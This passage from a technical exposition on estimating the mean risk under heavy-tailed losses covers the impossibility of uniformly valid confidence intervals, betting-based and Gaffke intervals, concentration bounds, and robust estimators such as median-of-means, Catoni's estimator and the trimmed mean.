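The t-test is valid only pointwise, meaning that for each distribution $P$ and each $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a sample size $N(P)$ beyond which the error probability is at most $0.05 + \varepsilon$. Uniform validity would require one $N$ that works for every $P$ in the family, and the example rules that out. For $p = 10^{-8}$ the test becomes accurate only after billions of observations. A user with a million observations doesn't know whether $N(P)$ is a thousand or a trillion, so the limit theorem gives no guarantee for that sample.

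The first of these variables never leaves $[-1, 1]$, so the t-test can fail badly even for bounded data. Romano and Wolf show that over all distributions on $[0,1]$, both the normal interval and the bootstrap interval (which resamples the data to estimate the spread of the average) have a worst-case coverage of zero. If a sample is all zeros, every resample is too, so the bootstrap estimates no spread. In *Exact, narrow and fast*, Abraham (2026) computed the coverage of the 95% t-interval for a variable with values 0, ½ and 1, over a grid of 3,321 distributions. The lowest coverage was 6% with 5 observations, 12% with 10 and 31% with 30. These figures match $1-(79/80)^n$, the chance that an outcome with probability 1/80, the smallest non-zero probability on the grid, appears at least once in $n$ observations. With a finer grid, the lowest coverage would be closer to zero.

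### A finite variance and a known variance

Mixing two distributions with finite variances gives another with a finite variance. The family of all such distributions therefore meets the three conditions, so knowing only that the variance is finite doesn't help bound the mean. Romano and Wolf note that the theorem holds even if every moment is finite. It also holds for a loss with a maximum that the learner doesn't know, because the family of all distributions on finitely many points meets the same conditions.

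A known upper bound $v$ on the variance is different, because a family with such a bound is not closed under mixing. To move the mean by $\Delta$, a component of probability $q$ must sit $\Delta/q$ away from the old mean, which adds $\Delta^2(1-q)/q$ to the variance. In the example with the loss of 1,000,000, the added variance is about 10 million. If the total may not exceed $v$, then

$$\Delta \le \sqrt{\frac{v\,q}{1-q}}.$$

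If 1,000 draws miss the component at least 5% of the time, $q$ is at most about 0.003. With $v = 1$, the largest shift that can go undetected is then about 0.055. Chebyshev's inequality also gives a valid interval, since it puts the sample average within $\sqrt{v/(n\delta)}$ of the mean with probability at least $1-\delta$. This distance is 0.14 for $\delta = 0.05$, and better estimators than the sample average give a smaller distance when $\delta$ is small.

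Bounds on other moments work similarly. If a non-negative loss has a $p$th moment $M_p \le M$ for known $M$ and some $p > 1$, a component of probability $q$ can raise the mean by at most $M^{1/p} q^{1-1/p}$, which goes to zero with $q$. At $p = 1$ the exponent of $q$ is zero, so the increase in the mean need not shrink with $q$. *Can we have it all?* (2025) uses moment restrictions to build confidence intervals for unbounded data. These intervals are slight modifications of the standard normal interval. They are valid at every sample size, and their coverage tends to the nominal level as $n$ grows.

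### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Losses are non-negative, so no distribution of losses has a negative mean, and condition 2 fails. The mixing argument still shows that a tiny probability of a huge loss can raise the mean by any amount, but mixing in a loss of zero with tiny probability $q$ lowers the mean by at most the fraction $q$. A lower confidence bound is therefore possible, but a useful upper bound, which a generalization guarantee needs, is not.

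A two-point distribution rules out a finite 95% upper bound on the mean, as in a proof in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021). Suppose a method returns a finite upper bound $u$ after seeing 1,000 losses of zero. Let the loss be zero with probability $0.06^{1/1000}$, about 0.9972, and $C$ otherwise. All 1,000 losses are then zero in 6% of samples. The mean is about $0.0028\,C$, which is above $u$ if $C$ is large enough. The bound is wrong in those 6% of samples, so it is not a 95% bound.

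The lower bound is easiest to understand as a bet. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) developed this approach for bounded data. To test whether the mean is $m$ or less, a statistician starts with one unit of money and bets that the losses will be high. Each loss $L$ multiplies the money by $1 + \lambda(L - m)$, where the statistician chooses $\lambda$ before seeing $L$. If the mean is at most $m$, the expected amount never rises above one unit, so by Markov's inequality the statistician ends with 20 units or more at most 5% of the time. Ending with at least 20 units therefore rules out a mean of $m$ or less at the 5% level. The argument requires that the money never become negative. Because losses are never below zero, choosing $0 \le \lambda \le 1/m$ ensures this, even if the loss has no maximum.

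Suppose ten losses all equal 5. With $\lambda = 1/m$, the statistician ends with $(5/m)^{10}$ units, which is at least 20 for every $m$ up to 3.71. So 3.71 is a 95% lower bound on the mean, with no assumption about the tail. For an upper bound, the statistician bets that losses will be low, and the factor becomes $1 + \lambda(m - L)$. When losses can be as large as $B$, the money is sure to stay non-negative only if $\lambda \le 1/(B-m)$. As $B$ grows, the largest permitted bet shrinks to zero, and the statistician can no longer win enough to rule out any high value of $m$.

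A bettor has to choose $\lambda$ in advance. In 2003 Wang and Zhao conjectured that one can instead use the best single $\lambda$ in hindsight, with the same threshold of 20 units. Zhu and Duchi (2026) proved this in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, as did another group independently. Zhu and Duchi also determined which means above $m$ a test can detect when the learner knows nothing about the tail. Detection depends on the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how hard two distributions are to tell apart, between the true distribution and the nearest one with mean at most $m$. If this distance is far below $1/n$, no test does better than guessing. A loss that is a million with probability 1 in 100,000 and ½ otherwise has a mean above 10, but it lies within about $10^{-5}$ of a distribution with mean ½, so a thousand draws are of no use for detecting the larger mean.

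As possible applications, Zhu and Duchi mention certifying that mean revenue exceeds a launch threshold and that mean spending stays within a budget. Their tests can do the first directly. The tests can also show that mean spending is over budget, but certifying from a sample that it is within budget requires a known maximum or some other known limit on the tail of spending.

### Intervals from a known range

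A known range, such as $[0,1]$, removes condition 2 because the mean must lie in that range. Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid interval in this case, and later research has mostly focused on narrowing it.

Anderson's method, from the late 1960s, draws a band around the empirical distribution function, which gives the fraction of the sample at or below each level. The band contains the true distribution function with probability 95%, and the interval for the mean consists of the means of all distributions inside the band. For uniformly distributed data, Romano and Wolf calculate a half-width of $1.36/\sqrt n$ for large $n$, compared with $0.57/\sqrt n$ for the normal interval, so Anderson's method needs nearly six times as much data for the same precision. Romano and Wolf also prove that no interval valid at every sample size can be reliably narrower than the normal one in large samples,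 and they construct a valid interval that matches the normal one's width in the limit.

At ordinary sample sizes this does widen the interval, but betting intervals reduce the extra width. For every candidate mean, a statistician runs one betting game in each direction and keeps the candidate unless either game makes enough money against it. According to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023), the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases with particular rules for choosing the stakes.

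Norbert Gaffke proposed a different method in 2005. For the lower endpoint, add one artificial observation at the bottom of the range, average the $n+1$ values with random weights that sum to one, and take a low quantile of the result. For the upper endpoint, put the artificial observation at the top of the range and take a high quantile. The known maximum enters the upper endpoint only through this one extra observation, but if the maximum is enormous, even a small weight on it makes the endpoint useless. The method's validity was a conjecture until July 2026, when Vlassis and Thomas (2026), in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, proved it. Abraham's comparison uses the same three-valued variable as before, with a nominal coverage of 95%:

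| Interval | Lowest coverage, $n=10$ | Lowest coverage, $n=30$ | Mean width, $n=10$ | Mean width, $n=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 0.963 | 0.954 | 0.472 | 0.268 |
| Betting (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas) | 0.982 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 0.323 |
| Anderson | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.648 | 0.426 |
| Hoeffding | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.728 | 0.470 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.847 |
| Student t | 0.118 | 0.314 | 0.451 | 0.251 |

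Abraham attributes the betting interval's 0.946 to approximations in the calculation. The t-interval gives up the guarantee and is only about 5% narrower than Gaffke's. The empirical Bernstein interval, which has a large constant in its range term, still covers the whole range at $n = 10$.

*Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) proves that Gaffke's interval is as narrow as the normal one in the limit, so little room for improvement remains in large samples. The paper also presents a valid test that is never worse than Gaffke's and sometimes better, but it has not yet led to a generally useful narrower interval. Gaffke's guarantee requires independent observations, whereas the betting interval in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) requires only that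 each observation have the same expected value given the earlier ones. It is the first betting interval to reach the normal width in the limit, and a version that adds external randomness was narrower than Gaffke's in the paper's simulations.

All these methods still need a known range. In a published comment on the betting paper (*Anthony C Davison and Igor Rodionov's contribution to the Discussion*), Davison and Rodionov wrote that known, bounded support "appears highly restrictive", though they saw potential for wider use in one of the paper's results.

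### Can the data confirm the assumption?

A learner who has to assume a range or a moment bound would like to check it, but no sample can show that an assumed range is wide enough. In *Testing the finiteness of the support of a distribution*, Delattre and Rosenbaum (2012) show that even an easier problem has no solution. No test can determine from integer-valued data whether the distribution has a maximum, even if the test only has to be right in the limit for each distribution separately. For any test that rarely raises a false alarm when a maximum exists, they construct a distribution without a maximum that the test fails to detect at infinitely many sample sizes. The construction repeats the mixing argument. It starts with a distribution on a few integers, waits for a sample size at which the test accepts that distribution, then adds the next integer with a probability so small that a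 sample of this size will almost never contain it, and continues forever.

The variance has the same problem. In the example with the loss of 1,000,000, the variance rises by 10 million, but 99% of samples are unaffected. Chen's notes list the variance among the quantities for which no statistic computed from the data is a reliable upper bound. To bound the variance, the learner needs a further assumption, such as a bound on the fourth moment or a known range, which raises the same question of whether the data can justify it.

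Data can refute a moment bound, however. Since $L^p$ is non-negative and has mean $M_p$, the betting argument gives a valid lower bound on $M_p$. It also gives one on the variance $\sigma^2$ if we split the sample into pairs, because half the squared difference within a pair is non-negative and has mean $\sigma^2$. If this lower bound is above the assumed $v$, the assumption is wrong, except with the chosen failure probability. If it is below $v$, the assumption could still be false. Only a bound that holds by construction needs no such check, such as the maximum of the log loss after mixing a model's output with a uniform distribution.

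### What tail-index estimates can show

Practitioners often judge tails by estimating the tail exponent $\alpha$, which must exceed 2 for the variance of a power-law loss to be finite. The usual tool is Hill's estimator. Sort the losses from the largest, $L_{(1)}$, downwards, choose a number $k$ of top losses, and compute

$$\frac{1}{\hat\alpha} = \frac1k \sum_{i=1}^k \log \frac{L_{(i)}}{L_{(k+1)}}.$$

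If the tail is exactly a power law above $L_{(k+1)}$, these logarithms behave like exponential variables with mean $1/\alpha$, and $\hat\alpha$ has a standard error of about $\alpha/\sqrt k$. For the Pareto loss with $\alpha = 1.5$ and $k = 100$, the estimate will usually fall between 1.2 and 1.8, which correctly indicates an infinite variance. Distinguishing $\alpha = 1.9$ from $\alpha = 2.1$ takes about 1,600 top losses, which means a sample of 32,000 if only the top 5% follow the power law.

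The learner also has to assume how far the real tail departs from an exact power law. *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* (2022) proves a lower bound on the length of any confidence interval for the exponent that is valid over a broad family of tails. It obtains a usable interval only by setting an upper bound on the bias.

An estimate of the exponent cannot show how the distribution behaves beyond the largest observation. Capping the Pareto loss at 1,000,000 makes its variance finite, but a sample of 10,000 differs from an uncapped one with probability of only about 1 in 100,000, so Hill's estimator gives about 1.5 either way. Conversely, mixing any distribution with a tiny proportion of an infinite-variance one makes its variance infinite but leaves most samples unchanged. No test can therefore distinguish finite from infinite variance with a guaranteed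 error rate at a fixed sample size. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) describes this as a general pattern in which tests fail because distributions on one side of a hypothesis are arbitrarily close to distributions on the other.

Tests for finite moments exist, but they rely on large samples and regular tails. The test in *Testing Finite Moment Conditions for the Consistency and the Root-N Asymptotic Normality* (2020) uses the limiting distribution of the largest observations, which has a single unknown parameter. Lorenzo Trapani's 2016 test adds artificial randomness to a sample moment and compares the result with the distribution it would have if the true moment were infinite. *Measuring productivity dispersion* (2019) applies Trapani's test to data on firms and points out that the test relies on the sample containing extreme values.

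An estimated exponent near 1.5 is a good reason to distrust a small assumed variance, because very large losses have already occurred. An estimate near 5 is weaker evidence for that assumption, because it supports a variance bound only if the same power law continues past the largest loss in the sample, where there is no data.

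## How does the sample average fail when losses are heavy-tailed?

Suppose a learner knows that the loss has variance $\sigma^2$ and nothing more about its tail. The average of $n$ independent losses has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Applying Markov's inequality to its squared error gives Chebyshev's inequality: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat R - R| \le \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\delta}}.$$

The error shrinks at the usual rate $1/\sqrt n$, but it grows quickly as the failure probability $\delta$ gets smaller. Bernstein's inequality avoids that growth but requires the losses to lie in a known range. Without such a range, the sample average's error can be as large as Chebyshev's inequality allows.

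### A distribution that nearly attains Chebyshev's bound

Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, proved this with a variable that takes only three values. Fix the sample size $n$ and an error $\eta$. Let the variable equal $n\eta$ or $-n\eta$ with probability $\sigma^2/(2n^2\eta^2)$ each, and zero otherwise. Its mean is zero and its variance is $\sigma^2$. Whenever exactly one of the $n$ observations is non-zero, the average is exactly $\eta$ or $-\eta$, so

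$$\Pr[\,|\hat R - R| \ge \eta\,] \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{n\eta^2}\left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{n^2\eta^2}\right)^{n-1}.$$

Chebyshev's inequality bounds the same probability above by $\sigma^2/(n\eta^2)$. For $\eta = \sigma/\sqrt{n\delta}$, this bound equals $\delta$, and the factor in brackets, raised to its power, is at least $1-\delta$. With $\sigma = 1$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the extreme values are about $\pm 316$, and each has probability 1 in 200,000. The sample average then differs from the true mean by at least 0.316 in 0.99% of samples, compared with Chebyshev's upper bound of 1%.

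This variable can be negative, but a non-negative loss can also serve as an example. Let the loss be $C$ with probability $\delta/n$ and zero otherwise. Its standard deviation is about $C\sqrt{\delta/n}$, so Chebyshev's error bound is about $C/n$. In about a fraction $\delta$ of samples, one large loss appears and raises the average to $C/n$, while the true mean is only $\delta C/n$.

For normal data, the error would be at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)/n}$. The table compares the two errors in units of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, the standard error of the average.

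| $\delta$ | Chebyshev | Normal data | Ratio of sample sizes for equal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 3.3 | 9.4 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 4.5 | 505 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 5.4 | 34,000 |

Lugosi and Mendelson call the dependence on $\delta$ exponentially worse. The difference is tolerable at $\delta = 0.05$, but it matters much more in a union bound over a class $H$, where the failure probability for each predictor has to be $\delta/|H|$. The sample size required by Chebyshev's inequality is then $\sigma^2|H|/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$, which grows linearly with $|H|$, while the size required by Hoeffding's inequality grows only with $\log|H|$.

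### Why the central limit theorem does not help

The central limit theorem implies that, for any distribution with finite variance, the error of the sample average approaches what it would be for normal data. But like the t-test, the theorem is valid only pointwise, meaning that the sample size needed depends on the distribution. For the distribution Catoni constructs for $n = 1{,}000$, the average does behave normally once a sample contains many extreme values, which takes several million observations. Even at that sample size, the average still has large errors for another distribution of the same kind.

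The theorem is also weak for a single, fixed distribution with a power tail. Suppose that $\Pr[L > t]$ falls like $t^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 2$, so that the variance is finite. A formula that Nagaev published in 1979, quoted by Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, gives for large $n$

$$\Pr[\hat R - R \ge \varepsilon] \approx \bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt n}{\sigma}\right) + n\Pr[L - R > n\varepsilon],$$

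where $\bar\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The first term is the central limit theorem's answer. The second is roughly the probability that one of the $n$ losses is large enough to cause the whole error alone.

Take the Pareto loss with $\Pr[L > t] = t^{-3}$ for $t \ge 1$, which has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, and let $n = 10{,}000$:

| Error $\varepsilon$ | Normal term | Single-loss term |
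|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.0012 |
| 0.03 | 0.00027 | 0.00037 |
| 0.05 | 0.000000004 | 0.00008 |
| 0.10 | below $10^{-30}$ | 0.00001 |

The normal approximation is reasonable for errors up to about 0.02, but at 0.05 it underestimates the probability by a factor of 20,000. So a learner can probably rely on it here for 95% or 99% confidence, but not for $\delta = 10^{-6}$.

More data improves this only slowly. The second term starts to dominate at about $\sqrt{(\alpha-2)\log n}$ standard errors, which for $\alpha = 3$ is 3.0 at $n = 10{,}000$ and 3.7 at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$.

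If the fourth moment is finite, the sample average still fails, but only at smaller $\delta$. Catoni also studies distributions with a known upper bound on the kurtosis $\kappa$, which is the fourth moment about the mean divided by $\sigma^4$. The error is roughly what it would be for normal data while $\delta$ is above $1/n$. For much smaller $\delta$, the worst-case error is about $(\kappa/(n\delta))^{1/4}$ standard errors, which again grows as a power of $1/\delta$. For example, when $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, Catoni's lower bound shows that some other distribution with the same kurtosis as the normal, $\kappa = 3$, has an error of at least 34 standard errors, compared with about 6.5 for normal data.

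### One big jump

The second term in Nagaev's formula reflects the one-big-jump phenomenon. When the average of heavy-tailed losses is far too high, the cause is almost always a single extreme observation.

When losses are heavy-tailed, one large loss is much more likely to cause a large error than two losses half the size. In the Pareto example, an error of 0.05 means that the sum of the losses is 500 too high. The chance that one of 10,000 losses exceeds 500 is about 8 in 100,000. The chance that two of them exceed 250 is about 2 in 10 million, nearly 400 times smaller. Halving the size of a loss makes it only $2^3 = 8$ times more likely, which is far too little to offset the need for a second rare event. For normal variables, the comparison goes the other way. The probability of one value near $x$ is roughly $e^{-x^2/2}$ and that of two values near $x/2$ is roughly $e^{-x^2/4}$, so a large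 error is more likely to be spread over many observations.

Berger and colleagues make the statement precise for errors beyond the switch-over point. Given that the sum exceeds its mean by at least $x$, the ratio of the largest observation to the excess tends to 1. Without that observation, the other $n-1$ have the same distribution in the limit as an ordinary sample. Near the switch-over point, one observation accounts for the entire excess with some probability, and otherwise no single observation accounts for a noticeable share of it.

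Large errors in the sample average have the same tail exponent $\alpha$ as a single loss. If one very large loss has pushed the average at least $\varepsilon$ above the true mean, the probability that the error is at least $y\varepsilon$, for $y \ge 1$, tends to $y^{-\alpha}$ as the sample grows. With $\alpha = 3$, about one in eight of these errors is at least $2\varepsilon$.

If the variance is infinite, with $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, the error has no normal regime. Every error that is large compared with the typical one comes from a single very large loss. For the Pareto loss with $\alpha = 1.5$ and mean 3, the average of 10,000 losses is above 4 in about 1% of samples and above 13 in about 0.03%, so an error ten times larger is only about 32 times less likely.

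When losses are heavy-tailed, a sample whose average greatly exceeds the risk usually contains one loss far larger than the rest. Robust estimators work by limiting the influence of such observations.

### The other direction

In the examples above with non-negative losses, the sample average fails only by overestimating the mean. A loss can't be less than zero, so one observation can pull the average at most $R/n$ below its expected value. The average falls far below the mean only if many losses are low at once, which is exponentially unlikely.

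Suppose that the moment $M_p$ is finite for some $p$ with $1 < p \le 2$. Then for every $t > 0$,

$$\Pr[R - \hat R \ge t] \le \exp\left(-\frac{p-1}{p}\cdot\frac{n\,t^{p/(p-1)}}{M_p^{1/(p-1)}}\right).$$

Equivalently, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \le \hat R + M_p^{1/p}\left(\frac{p}{p-1}\cdot\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{(p-1)/p},$$

and for $p = 2$ this is

$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{2M_2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

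The loss needs no maximum, and for $p < 2$ it needs no finite variance. The dependence on $\delta$ is logarithmic all the same.

The proof follows the three steps of Hoeffding's, with a different lemma at the end. For $u \ge 0$,

$$e^{-u} \le 1 - u + \frac{u^p}{p}.$$

The two sides agree at $u = 0$, and the right side minus the left has derivative $u^{p-1} - 1 + e^{-u}$. This is never negative: for $u \le 1$ we have $u^{p-1} \ge u$ and $e^{-u} \ge 1-u$, and for $u \ge 1$ we have $u^{p-1} \ge 1$. Now put $u = \lambda L$, take expectations and use $1 + x \le e^x$:

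$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda L}\right] \le 1 - \lambda R + \frac{\lambda^p M_p}{p} \le \exp\left(-\lambda R + \frac{\lambda^p M_p}{p}\right).$$

Markov's inequality and independence then give

$$\Pr[R - \hat R \ge t] \le \exp\left(-n\lambda t + \frac{n\lambda^p M_p}{p}\right),$$

and the best choice, $\lambda = (t/M_p)^{1/(p-1)}$, produces the stated bound. Non-negativity enters at the lemma, which fails badly for negative $u$, where $e^{-u}$ outgrows any power.

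For the Pareto loss with $\alpha = 1.5$ and $n = 100{,}000$, the average exceeds the mean by 1 or more in about 0.3% of samples. The probability that the average falls below the mean by 1 or more is less than $2 \times 10^{-16}$, by the inequality with $p = 1.36$, for which $M_p$ is about 10.7.

*A Bound on the Deviation Probability for Sums of Non-Negative Random Variables* (Maurer, 2003) gave the half-page proof above for $p = 2$, following a suggestion by Colin McDiarmid. The one-sided version of Bernstein's inequality is slightly tighter for identically distributed losses, but Maurer's inequality can be much tighter when the variables have very different means. Maurer was unsure whether his inequality had any practical use and thought it might be useful for teaching.

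Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, extended the result to moments of order below 2 and applied it to generalization. The error then shrinks like $n^{-(p-1)/p}$, which is $n^{-1/3}$ for $p = 1.5$. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice then carried the inequality over from averages to general functions of independent inputs in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*. In place of McDiarmid's limit on how much one input can change a function $f$, their version uses only the gap $D_k$ between $f$ and the highest value it could reach if the $k$-th input were different. If the $p$-th moments of these gaps, taken over the $k$-th input with the others held fixed, always sum to at most $V$, then

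$$\Pr[f - \mathbb{E}f \ge t] \le \exp\left(-\frac{p-1}{p}\cdot\frac{t^{p/(p-1)}}{V^{1/(p-1)}}\right).$$

Setting $f = -\hat R$ gives $D_k = L_k/n$ and $V = M_p n^{1-p}$, which recovers Aminian's bound with the same constants. We can also set $f$ to the largest gap $R(h) - \hat R(h)$ over a class, which leads to one-sided bounds that hold for all predictors in the class at once.

### What a one-sided bound is good for

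A generalization guarantee mostly has to rule out a risk far above the empirical risk, and the sample average is reliable in that direction. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice conclude that such a guarantee does not always require a robust estimator. A learner with one predictor, a fresh sample and a bound on $M_2$ can use the plain average.

To bound the excess risk of empirical risk minimization (ERM), the factor-two argument also needs the empirical risk of the best predictor $h^*$ not to be far above its true risk. A single very large loss can raise the empirical risk of $h^*$ enough that ERM picks a worse predictor. The one-sided bound would still hold for that predictor, but it wouldn't show that its risk is close to that of $h^*$.

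The bound also contains $M_2 = \sigma^2 + R^2$ where the normal approximation has $\sigma^2$. If a loss has mean 100 and standard deviation 1, the bound gives a margin of 7.7 for $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, while the normal approximation gives 0.05. A learner who knows that the loss never falls below some level can subtract that level first, which removes much of the excess margin.

And $M_2$, or a limit on it, still has to come from somewhere other than the sample. Take a loss of 1,000,000 with probability 1/100,000 and zero otherwise. The risk is 10 and $M_2$ is 10 million. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the margin is

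$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \cdot 10^7 \cdot \log 20}{1{,}000}} \approx 245.$$

About 99% of samples contain only zeros, so the learner usually reports that the risk is at most 245, which is correct but nearly 25 times the true risk. A learner who guessed from the zeros that $M_2 = 1$ would report a bound of 0.08 and be wrong in those same 99% of samples. If the learner knows only that the loss never exceeds 1,000,000, then $M_2 \le 1{,}000{,}000 \cdot R$. Putting this into the inequality and solving for $R$ gives a bound of about 5,990 when every observed loss is zero.

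Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of 447 and the exponential bound gives 245, so at this $\delta$ the exponential bound reduces the margin by less than half. At $\delta = 10^{-6}$, Chebyshev's inequality gives 100,000 and the exponential bound gives 526.

Most of the 245 is unavoidable for anyone who knows only that $M_2$ is at most 10 million. A loss that equals about 57,800 with probability just under 0.003, and zero otherwise, also satisfies that limit. Its risk is about 173, yet 5% of samples of this size contain only zeros. Any valid 95% bound must therefore be at least 173 when all the observed losses are zero. The one-sided inequality needs about 600,000 examples to reduce the margin to 10, the size of the risk itself, and a sample that large contains six of the large losses on average.

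## Which estimators of a mean do better than the sample average?

Median-of-means, Catoni's estimator and the trimmed mean all limit the influence of a single extreme loss. For every distribution with a finite variance $\sigma^2$, each has an error of at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, which is similar to the bound for normal data. Such an estimator is called sub-Gaussian, even if the data are not. All three also work when losses can be negative.

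### Median-of-means

The median-of-means estimator splits the $n$ losses into $k$ blocks of $m = n/k$ losses each, averages each block, and takes the median of the $k$ averages. Researchers in stochastic optimization, random sampling and data-stream algorithms independently developed versions of it in the 1980s and 1990s.

The proof that Lugosi and Mendelson give uses Chebyshev's inequality within blocks and Hoeffding's across them. A block average has variance $\sigma^2/m$, so by Chebyshev's inequality it lies within $2\sigma/\sqrt m$ of the true mean $R$ with probability at least 3/4. Call a block bad if its average lies further away than that. The median can be further away only if at least half of the blocks are bad. Since the blocks are independent and each is bad with probability at most 1/4, Hoeffding's inequality gives

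$$\Pr[\text{at least } k/2 \text{ bad blocks}] \le e^{-2k(1/4)^2} = e^{-k/8}.$$

Taking $k = 8\log(1/\delta)$, rounded up, makes this at most $\delta$. The distance $2\sigma/\sqrt m$ is then, apart from the rounding,

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality applies to the number of bad blocks because each block adds either 0 or 1 to the count, however large the losses are.

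Median-of-means works well on the three-valued distribution that nearly attains Chebyshev's bound. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that distribution takes the value zero and, very rarely, about $\pm 316$. The method uses 37 blocks, so a single extreme value moves only one block average away from zero. The other 36 averages are exactly zero, so the median is also zero.

On well-behaved data, median-of-means is less precise than the sample average. Minsker and Strawn showed that if the third moment is finite and $k$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, the median-of-means estimate is approximately normal with variance $\pi\sigma^2/(2n)$. The average has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so median-of-means needs about 57% more data for the same precision.

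### Catoni's estimator

The sample average is the number $y$ that solves $\sum_i (L_i - y) = 0$. In *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, Catoni applies a slowly growing function $\psi$ to each term and takes as the estimate the $y$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \psi\big(\lambda(L_i - y)\big) = 0, \qquad \psi(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\log\!\left(1 + |x| + \tfrac{x^2}{2}\right),$$

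where $\operatorname{sign}(x)$ is $1$ for positive $x$ and $-1$ for negative $x$. Near zero, $\psi(x)$ is close to $x$, so ordinary losses count almost in full. Further out it grows only logarithmically. For $\sigma = 1$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.054. A loss 10 standard deviations above $y$ then counts as if it were 9.7 away, a loss 100 away counts as 56, and a loss 1,000 away counts as 136.

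The proof has the same three steps as Hoeffding's. The function satisfies $e^{\psi(x)} \le 1 + x + x^2/2$ for every $x$, so its exponential moment is finite whenever the second moment of the loss is. Write $S(y)$ for the sum above. For any fixed $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{S(y)}\right] \le \left(1 + \lambda(R-y) + \tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}\left(\sigma^2 + (R-y)^2\right)\right)^n \le \exp\left(n\lambda(R-y) + \tfrac{n\lambda^2}{2}\left(\sigma^2 + (R-y)^2\right)\right).$$

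Take $y = R + \eta$. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1 - \delta/2$,

$$S(R+\eta) < -n\lambda\eta + \tfrac{n\lambda^2}{2}(\sigma^2+\eta^2) + \log(2/\delta).$$

Since $S$ decreases as $y$ grows, the estimate lies below $R + \eta$ whenever $S(R+\eta)$ is negative. So we want the smallest $\eta$ for which some $\lambda$ makes the right-hand side zero. The answer is

$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n(\sigma^2+\eta^2)}}, \qquad \eta = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n - 2\log(2/\delta)}},$$

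provided that $n > 2\log(2/\delta)$. The same argument shows that the estimate lies above $R - \eta$, and the two failure probabilities add up to $\delta$.

For large $n$ this is the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)/n}$ that holds for the average of normal data. No estimator can have a constant smaller than $\sqrt 2$ when $\delta$ is small, because the distributions with variance $\sigma^2$ include normal ones, for which the average is already optimal.

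However, $\lambda$ depends on $\sigma$. If the learner knows only an upper bound $v$ on the variance, the guarantee holds with $\sqrt v$ in place of $\sigma$, so overestimating the standard deviation tenfold makes the error bound ten times as large. When no good upper bound is known, Catoni uses Lepski's method, which computes an interval for each variance on a grid of assumed values and returns the middle of the smallest interval that intersects all the larger ones. If $\sigma$ lies between 1/100 and 100 times a guess, the error bound for $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$ is about $0.13\sigma$, compared with $0.054\sigma$ when $\sigma$ is known.

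### The trimmed mean

The most obvious remedy for extreme losses is to remove them, and the classical trimmed mean drops the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest before averaging. Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a variant that clips them instead. It uses half of the sample to choose a lower and an upper level, such that a fraction

$$\epsilon = \frac{32\log(8/\delta)}{3n}$$

of that half lies beyond each. It then moves every loss in the other half that lies outside the two levels to the nearer level, and averages. For $n = 10{,}000$, each level has 27 losses beyond it when $\delta = 0.05$ and 85 when $\delta = 10^{-6}$.

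The error has two parts. One is bias, because clipping changes the mean. With high probability, at most a fraction $2\epsilon$ of the distribution lies beyond either level, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the bias to a small multiple of $\sigma\sqrt\epsilon$. The other part is the random fluctuation of the clipped average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the levels are within $\sigma\sqrt{2/\epsilon}$ of the mean, so Bernstein's inequality applies with a range term of order

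$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\epsilon}\cdot\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ reduces the bias but widens the range of the clipped losses. When $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\log(1/\delta)/n$, both parts of the error are of order $\sigma\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$, and the total error is at most $9\sigma\sqrt{2\log(8/\delta)/n}$. The sample is split because Bernstein's inequality requires independent losses in a fixed range, and the clipped losses in the second half satisfy this once the first half has fixed the clipping levels.

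The trimmed fraction has to shrink as the sample grows, or the estimate may not converge to the mean. If the loss has an exponential distribution with mean 1, dropping 10% of the sample at each end gives an estimate that tends to 0.83. Such a shift is acceptable in much of classical robust statistics, where the goal is to estimate the centre of a distribution close to a known model, but not when estimating the risk, which is the mean loss.

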